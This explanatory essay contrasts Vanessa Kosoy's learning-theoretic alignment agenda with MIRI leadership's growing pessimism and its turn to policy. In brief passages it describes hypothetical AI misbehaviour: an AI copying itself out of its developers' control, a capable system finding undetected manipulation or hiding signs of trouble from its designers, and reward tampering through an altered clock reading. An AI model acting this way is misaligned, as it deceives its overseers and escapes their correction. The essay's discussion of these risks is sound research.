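# The learning-theoretic alignment agenda at MIRI: technical optimism and institutional pessimism

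## MIRI, the learning-theoretic agenda and the question of time

The learning-theoretic agenda is a programme of mathematical research on intelligent agents that Vanessa Kosoy first set out in 2018. Its purpose is to let people prove, under stated assumptions, that an artificial intelligence (AI) will act on human values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, provided part of the funding. Its leaders meanwhile came to think that alignment research would very probably finish too late. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the programme will lead to a solution, but unsure when. Much of the disagreement is about how many years remain, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

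AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals match what people value. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy gave several reasons for thinking it is hard. Human values are the product of evolutionary accidents on one planet, so they make up a tiny part of the range of values a mind could have. Enough brute-force search will produce capable agents, as evolution produced the human brain, but nothing comparable steers those agents towards human values (Kosoy credits this point to Nate Soares, MIRI's president). An AI that did nothing would be harmless but useless, since somebody else could still build a dangerous one, so Kosoy wants aligned systems strong enough to defend against dangerous ones. Engineers usually get things to work by trial and error, which fails once a single error can kill everyone. Kosoy concedes that these are all arguments from first principles, but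 replies that unmistakable evidence, such as an AI copying itself out of its developers' control, would probably appear only when it was almost too late to act.

### MIRI before and after 2013

MIRI has changed direction several times. According to the history it published with a new strategy (MIRI, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in better reasoning. It did not make agent foundations, theoretical research on what rational agency is, its main focus until 2013.

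Soares and Benya Fallenstein argued for that research in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* on the grounds that designing an aligned system smarter than humans requires theory that designing a misaligned one does not. MIRI's researchers studied, for example, how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself and is larger than it. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described the goal as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. The researchers did not expect their answers to be blueprints. Soares's example of deconfusion was infinity. A ten-year-old gets confused when asking what infinity plus eight is, as did the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student today does not, because later mathematicians worked out the concepts.

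In 2017 MIRI began a second, engineering-heavy programme alongside the first. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions and looked for ways of building AI that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's neural networks. They kept most of the technical details private. Soares still thought it very possible then to clear up enough confusion before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but by December 2020 had written that the new programme had "largely failed".

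MIRI then spent two years looking for better plans. In 2023, under its new chief executive Malo Bourgon, it made policy and public communication its priority because its leaders had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time, as MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) put it. The agent foundations team left in the middle of 2024. By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) had one team for communications and one for governance, and supported only a small amount of alignment research in-house. Its updates from autumn 2026 are policy memos and public commentary.

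Kosoy published the learning-theoretic agenda a year after MIRI had begun to put its main effort into the engineering programme. The agenda belongs to the same family as agent foundations, but MIRI never staked its strategy on it. When Soares announced a failure in 2020, he was referring to the engineering programme, not Kosoy's agenda.

### Kosoy, Appel and their place at MIRI

Kosoy took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then worked in the software industry for 16 years, mostly on computer vision algorithms. She came to AI risk by accident, through papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter on mathematical models of general intelligence. She told Petillo that the danger became real to her once she could describe values as a function and an agent as something that maximizes it, because nothing in the mathematics guarantees that those values are kind. She began posting her own ideas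 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish. She was then invited to workshops, and eventually MIRI offered to pay for her work. A later grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, let her do it full-time.

Kosoy did this work from Israel. On her LessWrong profile, she described herself as a MIRI research associate, which meant that she received money from the institute but was not an employee and did not know its internal operations or secrets. Her optimism therefore cannot have rested on unpublished results from the engineering programme. MIRI's *Our Team* page also listed her under research associates, apart from the full-time research staff. When people cite Kosoy as an example of optimism "inside MIRI", they are referring to a funded affiliate who did not work in the Berkeley office where MIRI's leaders set strategy.

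Kosoy's closest collaborator is Alexander Appel, who also writes under the name Diffractor. Together they developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when it can describe only part of its world. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's application for funding for a third researcher, lists her and Appel as the whole team of their group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Her more recent profile describes her as CORAL's research lead and a doctoral student at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa.

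### A theory of agents first, proofs second

The learning-theoretic agenda is one approach to the question of agent foundations. MIRI's own researchers had often approached agency through mathematical logic and proof theory, whereas Kosoy starts from learning. She informally defines an agent as a system that has goals, learns a sophisticated model of the world and uses the model to make long-term plans. This definition includes humans and would include aliens. She wants to make it mathematically exact before proving things about which agents are aligned.

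Learning theory is the mathematics of how well a learner can perform in an environment it doesn't know at the start, and how quickly it can reach that level. For example, someone starting a job in a new town might be able to drive to work over a bridge or through a tunnel. The driver's *reward* each morning is the number of minutes to spare before work. A *hypothesis* is a complete account of the traffic, such as "the bridge is always quicker" or "the bridge is quicker except on market days". The *prior* is how much weight the driver gives each hypothesis before the first morning. A sensible prior favours simple hypotheses over elaborate ones, which is Occam's razor. The driver adjusts the weights after every trip. A *policy* is a rule for choosing a road given everything the driver has seen so far.

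Suppose taking the bridge leaves a driver twenty minutes for coffee and taking the tunnel leaves twelve. A driver who tries the tunnel ten times before settling on the bridge loses eighty minutes compared with someone who already knew the town. That loss is the *regret*. A *regret bound* is a theorem that caps the regret of a given method in every town of some class. If the cap grows more slowly than the number of mornings, the average loss per morning shrinks towards zero, and we can say the driver has learned the town.

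The word "every" matters because a policy can be the best possible on average, over all the towns that the prior allows, and still do badly in the town where the job happens to be. Kosoy (2023) applies this point to AI in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, arguing that we observe only one universe, so a guarantee about the average universe is not obviously worth much.

Real life is harder than choosing between the bridge and the tunnel. If a third road crosses a frozen lake and the ice breaks, the driver has no chance to learn from the mistake, and a cap on regret that assumes the driver can always recover no longer applies. Kosoy calls such an irreversible step a *trap*. The traffic also depends on thousands of other drivers, some of whom are guessing what everybody else will do, so the true explanation may be too complicated for the driver to consider. Learning theorists call this *nonrealizability*,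 and infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to deal with it.

A further difficulty, closer to alignment, is that standard theory makes an agent's reward depend on what the agent observes, whereas people care about things they never observe, such as how many strangers fall ill with malaria. If the driver's reward is the reading on the dashboard clock, turning the clock back is as good as finding a faster road. Kosoy's starting model, AIXI, has the same defect. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world and favours the short ones. No computer could run AIXI, but Kosoy says that if one could, the result would be extremely unsafe, because everything would depend on giving it the right goal.

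Kosoy compares the proofs such a theory would allow to security proofs in cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure does not stop someone from using their birthday as a password, but it does establish that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold, so engineers know to check those assumptions. Without a theory, they have a chain of plausible steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an unnoticed assumption. Kosoy also thinks that experiments alone are not enough, since a trend measured on today's systems may not hold for systems that are larger or work differently.

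Kosoy argues for studying agency in general, not just the parts with an obvious link to safety. If nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency, then a given AI either lacks it and is probably too weak to protect anyone, or has it for reasons nobody knows and is probably misaligned. The second half of this argument depends on alignment being a small target that any unexplained phenomenon is likely to make designers miss. Someone who thinks the target is larger, or that testing can correct a near miss, can accept everything else she says about learning without thinking that a complete theory is necessary.

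### Three claims about a solution

A person who is optimistic about this research might believe any of the following:

1. A rigorous solution to alignment exists, and people can find it.
2. The learning-theoretic agenda will lead to it.
3. It will arrive in time, that is, before AI systems capable of causing human extinction.

In 2023, Kosoy wrote that she was fairly optimistic about the agenda leading to a solution, but that it was much harder to say whether the solution would come in time. Marcus Ogren, her spouse, took a similar view in a comment on the same overview. Ogren's best guess was that some version of Physicalist Superimitation, the alignment protocol Kosoy has proposed, could become a provably aligned AI "given enough time". Ogren thought it far more likely that the agenda would help in smaller ways, by giving other researchers tools and warnings.

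| | A solution exists and people can find it | The agenda will lead to it | It will arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2023 | Yes, by implication | Fairly optimistic | Hard to say |
| Ogren | Yes, given enough time | Best guess is yes, given enough time | Left open |
| MIRI leadership, 2024 | Possible in principle, with doubts about present-day humans | No separate judgement | Very unlikely |

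According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. More time would not remove their disagreement with Kosoy, which is about how to use that time. She told Petillo that if governments do manage to delay dangerous AI, the delay should be used to develop foundational theory.

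Kosoy said in the same interview that she expected multiple decades to pass before AI posed an existential risk, and that this was the only thing making her less pessimistic than other people at MIRI. Her relative optimism about timing is therefore mostly a forecast about AI development, and evidence that AI is arriving sooner would weaken it without affecting any of the agenda's theorems.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these three claims, but none settles all of them. Published statements show what Kosoy and MIRI's leaders believed on a given date and why, though their reasons may be good or bad. The agenda's theorems are true wherever their assumptions hold, so it is useful to ask how closely those assumptions match the world. The theorems don't show how soon further results will come. The protocol matters because people could have a complete theory of agents and still be unable to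 make an agent care about them. A serious gap in the protocol would count against the agenda even if all the mathematics were correct.

The publication record shows how quickly the agenda has progressed, but not how much work remains. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that most of the work still lay ahead. Polls of MIRI's researchers can show whether the leaders' pessimism was widely shared, although in so small a group one unusual answer shifts the average. Funding records show what MIRI was willing to pay for, but they are the weakest guide to belief, because a funder may sensibly back a project it expects to fail if success would be valuable enough and the project costs little.

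## What MIRI's leaders published about solving alignment in time

MIRI's leaders became pessimistic in stages. In 2020 they abandoned one of their own projects. By 2022 Yudkowsky was dismissing nearly all alignment research, and since 2023 MIRI has wanted governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI.

### From one failed project to a failing field

When Soares wrote that the 2017 engineering programme had "largely failed", he meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts there, as he explained in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). He didn't know whether the team had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, and he still had some hope for the theory. Time pressure was part of his reason for stopping. He argued that if work under a deadline is going slowly enough, researchers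 do better to drop it and look for something that could still shape the first AGI systems.

MIRI's research leaders were also pessimistic about most of the proposals that other groups had made. But they were still looking for a technical plan, and one option they considered was to house a wider range of research approaches. In the same post, MIRI picked out infra-Bayesianism as one of its two most interesting pieces of public work that year, because it seemed applicable to so many separate problems in the theory of agents. (The other was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not take the boundary between agent and environment as given.)

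Yudkowsky was much gloomier by September 2021, when he took questions in an online chat that MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When someone asked how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could dictate their work, he first answered "I don't know", then added that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He could only hope for a "miracle", meaning that his picture of the problem would turn out to be wrong in a way that made things easier.

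Yudkowsky blamed the technical problem more than politics. Even if a few careful projects reached AGI first and cooperated perfectly, he expected others to catch up within three months to two years. The careful projects would therefore have to use their AGI to stop everyone else, and he thought an AGI powerful enough to do that was too hard to align in the time available. One participant objected that this sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity could agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that no remotely plausible amount of coordination would achieve that. He also doubted the value of making the public afraid of AI, which might gain a few months or a couple of years that nobody knew how to use.

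On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted "Death With Dignity" on LessWrong. The title was a joke, but the pessimism was sincere. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a critical response, summarizes the post as arguing that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. On this summary, the post concludes that people should try to maximize the log odds of survival and think of doing so as dying with dignity. The response grants the bad odds for the sake of argument but objects that this frame of mind seems depressing and unlikely to help anyone do good work.

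The odds of survival are the probability that humanity survives divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is about 18 times as large a gain as raising it from 50% to 51%. Someone who measures progress in log odds can think success very unlikely and still think the work is worth doing.

Yudkowsky gave his full technical case for pessimism that June in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022). He would settle for an AGI that could carry out some enormous engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not ask for proofs, or for an AI that shared human values exactly. Kosoy's standard is far higher, but it doesn't explain the leaders' pessimism, since they expected people to fail to meet even Yudkowsky's.

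He also wrote that none of this was impossible in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any human, in six months, because the ideas that work in practice would turn out to be simple. But in his view, researchers face a deadline and must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everybody. He thought either condition alone would be a terrible challenge. If the big AI developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless computer hardware and software stopped improving entirely, worldwide.

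### From research to a halt

MIRI now asks for a worldwide stop of roughly this kind. In MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, Bourgon wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Bourgon explained that MIRI had until recently put much more hope in a technical way of stopping the spread of AGI than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious.

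Events in 2023 changed that. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. Meanwhile, politicians and the public took arguments about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save anyone, but he thought every other known plan was even less likely to. The change of strategy therefore doesn't show that MIRI's leaders had lost all hope in research. Bourgon's doubts about alignment research were also conditional, since he thought it would probably run out of time if policy failed to give it more.

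In May 2024, MIRI said its aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. That December, it wrote that alignment research, including its own, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now considered a catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and anything like the present understanding of AI. MIRI quoted this central claim when it asked for donations at the end of that year. Yudkowsky and Soares denied that the situation was hopeless, on the grounds that people can still prevent anyone from building superintelligence. A finished version of Kosoy's theory would be a different understanding of AI, so the claim would not obviously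 apply to an AI built on it, but it does apply to any superintelligence that arrives before such a theory is ready.

MIRI's governance team has since worked on the details of a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances, leave today's safe applications in use and last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

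The strategy did not change in 2026, and donors strongly supported it. Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and reported six new papers by the institute's governance team. More recently, Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed a statement by Aaron Scher about the extinction threat on behalf of MIRI. MIRI's website also carries an edited version of *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky still describes the problems as ones people are "not on course to solve in practice in time".

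### The argument behind the statements

The reasons that MIRI's leaders gave over these years fit together as one argument:

1. People understand far less about aligning smarter-than-human AI than they need to.
2. Researchers, including MIRI's own, have made little progress in closing that gap.
3. Smarter-than-human AI may be only a few years away.
4. Most alignment researchers are not working on the central difficulty.
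5. The field cannot tell real progress from fake, so more money and people will not speed it up much.

Therefore, researchers are very unlikely to solve alignment in time.

A large gap, slow progress and little time are enough to support the conclusion if the pace of research stays the same. The claims about misdirected work and poor judgement are meant to answer the objection that research could speed up as money and talent arrive.

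Bourgon wrote that AGI might be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to be thirty or more years away. Most of the MIRI researchers who answered a poll in 2023 expected it within ten years. Soares's 2021 forecast, which prefaces the published chat with Yudkowsky, was less definite. He put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%, and thought the news that somebody was on the brink of it might come in two years or in twenty. So MIRI's leaders were already very pessimistic when they still allowed for several decades, which suggests that much of their pessimism came from how hard they thought alignment was.

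Yudkowsky thinks alignment is hard mainly because developers can train an AI safely only while it is too weak to hurt them, and must then rely on that training once the AI is strong. In the 2021 chat he imagined developers who train a young AI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in special contexts. If they then made the AI much more capable without retraining it, he expected it to work out the right answer anyway, because the general machinery that makes it good at arithmetic would generalize further than the special training. He expected the same of an AI trained not to manipulate people. It would use its general planning ability to find new forms of manipulation that its trainers had never marked as bad and could not detect.

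One participant doubted this, arguing that a system able to solve complicated problems for people would need "deep patches" and that attentive designers would see signs of trouble before it became powerful. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently smart system would have a reason to hide those signs. They disagreed about whether evidence from weak systems applies to strong ones, and neither had a strong system to examine.

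This complaint is hard to apply to Kosoy, who is trying to work out what goals and learning are in general rather than patch trained systems. Yudkowsky did not say in the chat whether he thought her work addressed the central difficulty. He named Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Stuart Armstrong and Jessica Taylor as people whose work was an exception to the general waste, but not Kosoy, although he also credited unnamed people at MIRI with useful ideas. His direct replies to Kosoy are better evidence of his opinion of her work.

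### Telling real progress from fake

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that the alignment field mostly contains people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He thought nobody corrected them because the field had no "recognition function", or reliable way to recognize real progress, so a billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise. He didn't expect much from hiring proven geniuses either, because they had made their names in fields where good and bad results quickly become obvious, and funders could not tell which of them were doing good alignment work without his close supervision. He had a little more hope in promising large rewards to anyone whose work later turned out to be good, though somebody would still have to judge that work.

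If hardly anyone can recognize progress on alignment, hardly anyone can know how little there has been. Yudkowsky thinks that he can, so an outsider who accepts the argument has to trust him on the kind of question that outsiders supposedly can't check. The argument also complicates MIRI's policy work. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, objected that if society can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, policymakers can't tell that Yudkowsky is right either. Someone from MIRI replied that policymakers don't need to settle how many generations away a solution is, and that they can more easily see that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree on how to solve it.

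Kosoy has a partial answer, because a competent mathematician can check whether a proof is valid. Deciding whether the proof's assumptions describe a real AI is harder, and takes the sort of judgement that Yudkowsky thinks almost nobody has.

### Too little time or too little ability

Soares and Yudkowsky think people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. This is more pessimistic than thinking there is too little time, because ordinary researchers might solve in fifty years a problem they have no hope of solving in ten. One method they suggest is uploading, or running a working copy of a person's brain on a computer.

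In another footnote to the 2024 update, MIRI supported this proposal by arguing that officials would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume building AI. It said that enhancing people carries far lower risks and that it is much clearer whether enhancement has worked. Soares thus expected governments to have the same trouble recognizing success that Yudkowsky saw in the field.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be pessimistic in somewhat different ways. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that even thirty to fifty years of hard work would not get this civilization to alignment unless it first augmented human intelligence. This is consistent with *AGI Ruin*, where he did not claim that alignment would be impossible for human scientists if they had a hundred years *and* unlimited retries. In his "sharp left turn" post, Soares called it flatly false that he thought the problem extraordinarily hard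 on a purely technical level. He considered it a fairly normal problem of mastering a scientific field, but was less hopeful because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts.

A thirty-year halt would largely address Bourgon's worry but would do little to address Yudkowsky's. It might address Soares's if enough people spent that time on the hard parts, though his preference for enhancement suggests that he wouldn't rely on this happening.

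MIRI did not adopt the stronger view as an institution. Bourgon noted that people there had different levels of hope, and did not include human enhancement among MIRI's three objectives, which were policy, communications and research. The halt MIRI wants would last until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, had "drastically changed". A successful theory of agents could in principle produce that change without enhanced humans.

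The statements offer very little argument for the claim about ability, considering how strong it is. One commenter, who had been urging enhancement since 2011, remarked that MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and now looked overconfident about how difficult it is. A past error of this kind is a reason to treat the current estimate as very uncertain, though it doesn't prove that the estimate is too pessimistic.

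### The case for a sudden breakthrough

Another reader of the 2024 update challenged both kinds of pessimism. This reader thought people might solve technical alignment, or at least clear up much of the confusion, within ten years and without human enhancement. The reader estimated that only about ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader compared them with the physicists of the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, because they took absolute rest for granted. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but did not arrive at the theory, and progress came quickly once Einstein dropped the assumption.

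This is a good answer to the premise about slow progress. If a dozen or so people with similar assumptions have failed, we learn only a little about what a larger and more varied group would do. The reader also largely agrees that few people have worked on the problem directly, but finds this hopeful, since a neglected problem may be easier than it looks. On the size of the gap, the reader replies that a problem can look hopeless until someone finds the right concepts.

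The reply is less convincing on timing. Most of MIRI's researchers expected to have about ten years, so even the reader's hopeful estimate leaves no margin. A sudden breakthrough can also take a long time to arrive, as in the reader's own example, where physicists went wrong for decades first.

The comparison with relativity is weakest on how a breakthrough would be recognized. The reader expects a breakthrough to look odd to outsiders until somebody presents it in a form that "clicks" for everyone else. But physicists could test relativity by experiment, and they survived every experiment that went against them. The decisive test of an alignment theory may be one that nobody survives if the theory is wrong.

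On ability, the reader claimed only that nobody has ruled out success by unenhanced humans. This claim is modest, but Soares and Yudkowsky need more than the failures so far to rule out such success. Bourgon agreed that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction, so the remaining disagreement is about how likely a breakthrough is. The reply is a reason to be less confident that success is "very unlikely" and to fund programmes that start from unusual assumptions, as Kosoy's does, but not to expect any particular one to finish within ten years.

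### The research MIRI kept

MIRI never said it was giving up alignment research entirely. In 2021 and 2022 it continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale, keeping the team the same size and not trying to expand it. Bourgon's January 2024 update listed a "portfolio of research" among MIRI's three objectives and included a plan to expand the research team. By December 2024 MIRI was promising only to support "some" alignment research, and a year later only a small amount.

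The agent foundations team had left MIRI in between. A supporter wrote in a comment under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter that they had at first thought this was a really bad move, because the research might be critical and should be ready in case AI systems could one day help with it. After talking to the team, the supporter decided the team would be better off with its own institution than inside one that was "not hopeful about their work".

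In a discussion under MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, one employee, giving a personal opinion, still called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to how AI researchers discuss agency. By that standard, research can succeed by changing how people think about agents, even if nobody uses it to align an AI in time. The same employee considered the big research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. Neither the January nor the December 2024 update mentions Kosoy's agenda.

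## Kosoy's stated optimism and her exchange with Yudkowsky

Kosoy has explained her optimism across LessWrong comments, an overview of the agenda, a review of another researcher's essay and an interview. She is consistently more hopeful about the theory than about whether it will arrive in time. She and Yudkowsky have argued directly at least twice, and the second time he told her that she had misdescribed his position.

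### Hope for the theory

By April 2022, Kosoy had written a comment about where she differed from Yudkowsky, and another LessWrong user quoted two of its points. The first was that she had a model of what a good theory of rational agents would look like and "a concrete pathway towards constructing it", whereas she took Yudkowsky to believe that such a theory was far off. The second was that she was optimistic about explaining deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind today's AI, and thought people would more likely than not have a pretty good theory of it within a decade.

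A pathway to a theory of agents is not a full pathway to alignment, and Kosoy gave a date only for the theory of deep learning. She told Petillo that researchers might eventually combine the two theories to prove things about neural networks, or at least to make strong arguments. Alternatively, they could use the theory of agents to invent new algorithms that they would understand from the start. Failing both, they could design practical systems by analogy with simpler ones that they can analyse, as engineers did when they modelled deep Q-learning on the older Q-learning algorithm. Only the first plan needs a theory of deep learning, and in 2024 Kosoy said that researchers were still not close to a full one.

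In her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy mostly stood by the philosophy she had published in 2018, although her priorities had shifted slightly. She thought progress had been pretty good for the hours people had put in, and that nothing they had run into cast doubt on the whole project. This is some evidence in the agenda's favour, because a simple flaw at its centre would probably have shown up within five years. But Kosoy was judging her own work, and most of the project was still to be done, so most of the obstacles may not have appeared yet.

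She also disagreed with Soares's claim that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme achieves little. Kosoy replied that her agenda had plenty of well-defined problems that people could attack in parallel, and that she planned to put considerable effort into recruiting. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, her page of short notes on LessWrong, links to calls from February 2025 and January 2026 for people to work under her mentorship. If Kosoy is right, money and talent could speed up her agenda, though Yudkowsky doubts they could speed up the field in general.

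According to another LessWrong commenter, Kosoy estimated a 30% chance of success. The commenter argued that anyone who speeds up unsafe AI leaves her less time to work and so presumably lowers that chance. On this reading, the 30% covers timing as well as theory, and she could be much more confident about the theory alone. For example, a 60% chance that the agenda eventually leads to a solution, and a 50% chance that the solution then arrives early enough, would give 30%. Kosoy's reported estimate is far more hopeful than anything MIRI's leaders were writing.

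### Hope for more time

In December 2023, Kosoy reviewed an essay in which Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had listed his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. In her review, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (Kosoy, 2023), she wrote that she was more optimistic than Yudkowsky overall because she expected dangerous AI to take longer and believed in her own research agenda.

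This does not quite fit what she told Petillo in 2024, that having more time was the *only* thing that made her less pessimistic than other people at MIRI. She may have been speaking loosely, and she was comparing herself with a whole group rather than with Yudkowsky. The two reasons are also hard to separate, because faith in the agenda is a reason to expect survival only if one also thinks there is time to finish it before dangerous AI arrives.

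Her forecast also depends on her theory. She wrote in the review that her theorizing had led her to several key algorithmic properties that humans seem to have and the best AI systems of 2023 lacked. She thought AI developers would need qualitatively new ideas to achieve them, so she expected a longer wait than Christiano or Yudkowsky did. If she is wrong about what an agent needs, she may be wrong about both the agenda and the time available to complete it. Outsiders cannot check her list of properties because she deliberately left out the details. She told Petillo that speculation about how to make AI more powerful was not good information to have out there.

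Kosoy has also described an "imitation plateau", a scenario in which AI becomes very useful long before it becomes superhuman. An AI that learns by imitating people might come close to human ability while still missing some ingredients of general intelligence, because one human mind is easier to model than the whole world it has to deal with. Automation would be well under way, but developers could not easily push such an AI far beyond the people it imitates. The plateau would end when somebody, perhaps with the help of AI researchers, found the missing ingredients.

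One reader objected that the plateau would be short, because developers could assemble many near-human imitations into an organization more capable than any person, then train a new AI to imitate the organization. Kosoy replied that the second step might fail because the organization could be too complicated for the learning algorithm to model. In the plateau scenario, AI taking over a great deal of human work would not necessarily mean that superhuman AI is near. Her forecast is also difficult to test, since she would expect to see impressive systems on the plateau.

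In the review, Kosoy considered it fairly plausible that AI would advance in sudden jumps, and she adapted a model of Christiano's to show one way this could happen. Christiano's model was the equation dx/dt = x², where x is the level of technology and t is time. Its solution is a smooth curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. Kosoy suggested using two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in mundane ways, such as better tools, and one for AI designed specifically to improve itself. In her version, progress follows whichever curve is higher.

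Suppose each curve follows the equation dx/dt = ax², with a larger constant *a* for the self-improving AI. The time left until a curve reaches infinity is then 1/(ax). Kosoy gave no numbers, but if *a* is ten times as large on the second curve, progress becomes ten times faster when that curve overtakes the first. An explosion that looked twenty years away would then be two years away. So even if Kosoy is right that decades remain, people might get little warning that time is running out.

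### Training or despair

Kosoy opened the April 2022 exchange by complaining that MIRI had been "very gung-ho" about logic and causal networks (diagrams of which things influence which) while mostly ignoring learning theory.

In the 2023 review, Kosoy explained her objection to logic. In her view, people reason by performing experiments, some only in their heads, building models that explain the results, and using those models to decide what to do or think about next. They do not reason by searching for formal proofs. Even someone checking a mathematical proof relies on a learned model of mathematical language. She thought much of MIRI's research mistakenly treated proof as a good model of reasoning in general.

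Yudkowsky replied that he disagreed with her description of events. He said MIRI had "looked under some street lights where the light was better", an allusion to the joke about a man who drops his keys elsewhere but looks for them under a street lamp because he can see there. He did not think the people blundering around in the dark were helping much, partly because they tended to continue until a bad solution got past their blurry standards. MIRI also wanted to train people on problems with sharp formal criteria, where even an inexperienced thinker has to accept that a wrong answer is wrong. Somebody in the thread added that this had been the explicit idea at the time.

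Kosoy asked Yudkowsky whether he meant that the research had been a training exercise or that it had come from despair. If it was a training exercise, she asked, why not move on, since it had done its job and perhaps outlived its usefulness? If it came from despair, and MIRI worked on the problems it could make progress on because that was its best chance, even though the solution probably lay elsewhere, why had he been so pessimistic from the start? Yudkowsky does not appear to have told her which he meant.

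His explanation also leaves most of her complaint unanswered. It accounts for MIRI's choice of formal problems, but not for its preference for logic over learning theory. Learning theory has sharp criteria too, since a researcher either proves a regret bound or does not, so people could have trained on it just as well. There may have been other good reasons to prefer logic.

Kosoy agreed that the street light had been useful, but she did not think the solutions were under it. By her account, it helped researchers define several problems that matter for a theory of agents. In one, an agent faces somebody who has already predicted its choice. In another, an agent must decide whether to trust a successor that is smarter than itself and whose actions it therefore can't foresee.

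She also defended some blundering, because scientists rarely go straight from a problem to its solution. They try many things, some out of curiosity, and learn which concepts were the right ones only as results accumulate. She conceded that there might not be time for this, then added that she was "not so sure". Her disagreement with Yudkowsky about method is therefore partly about how much time there is, since trying many things takes a community longer than going directly to the answer.

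### Earlier theories as a precedent

Kosoy guessed at the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's pessimism. Researchers who develop a theory of rational agency get little feedback from experiments in the early stages, so perhaps the work requires almost impossibly precise thinking. She answered with a list of mathematical theories from the last hundred years or so:

- John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, which describes how a consistent agent chooses under risk
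- game theory
- the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a simple idealized machine can compute anything that a person can compute by following rules
- information theory
- complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need
- Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction built into AIXI

In each case, she argued, people started from an imprecise concept, had little data and still made enormous progress. These theories also look like parts of a theory of rational agents, so researchers would be extending existing work rather than attempting something nobody had done before.

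The Church–Turing thesis is probably her best example. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others defined computation in ways that looked very different, then found that all the definitions covered the same functions. That agreement persuaded almost everyone, without any experiment, that this was the right concept of computation. Kosoy looks for this kind of evidence. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she recommends starting with plausible assumptions, building a theory on them, and seeing whether it is rich, fits with other knowledge, explains things and is useful. Yudkowsky's claim that the field cannot recognize progress looks too strong if mathematicians have recognized it this way before.

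However, the list contains only successes. To estimate the odds for the next vague concept, we would also need to know how many such concepts never led to a good theory, and those failures are easy to forget. Some of the successes also had practical help. Claude Shannon developed information theory at Bell Labs, where engineers could measure how well messages got through a noisy line, but nobody can yet measure how well a superhuman agent has absorbed human values.

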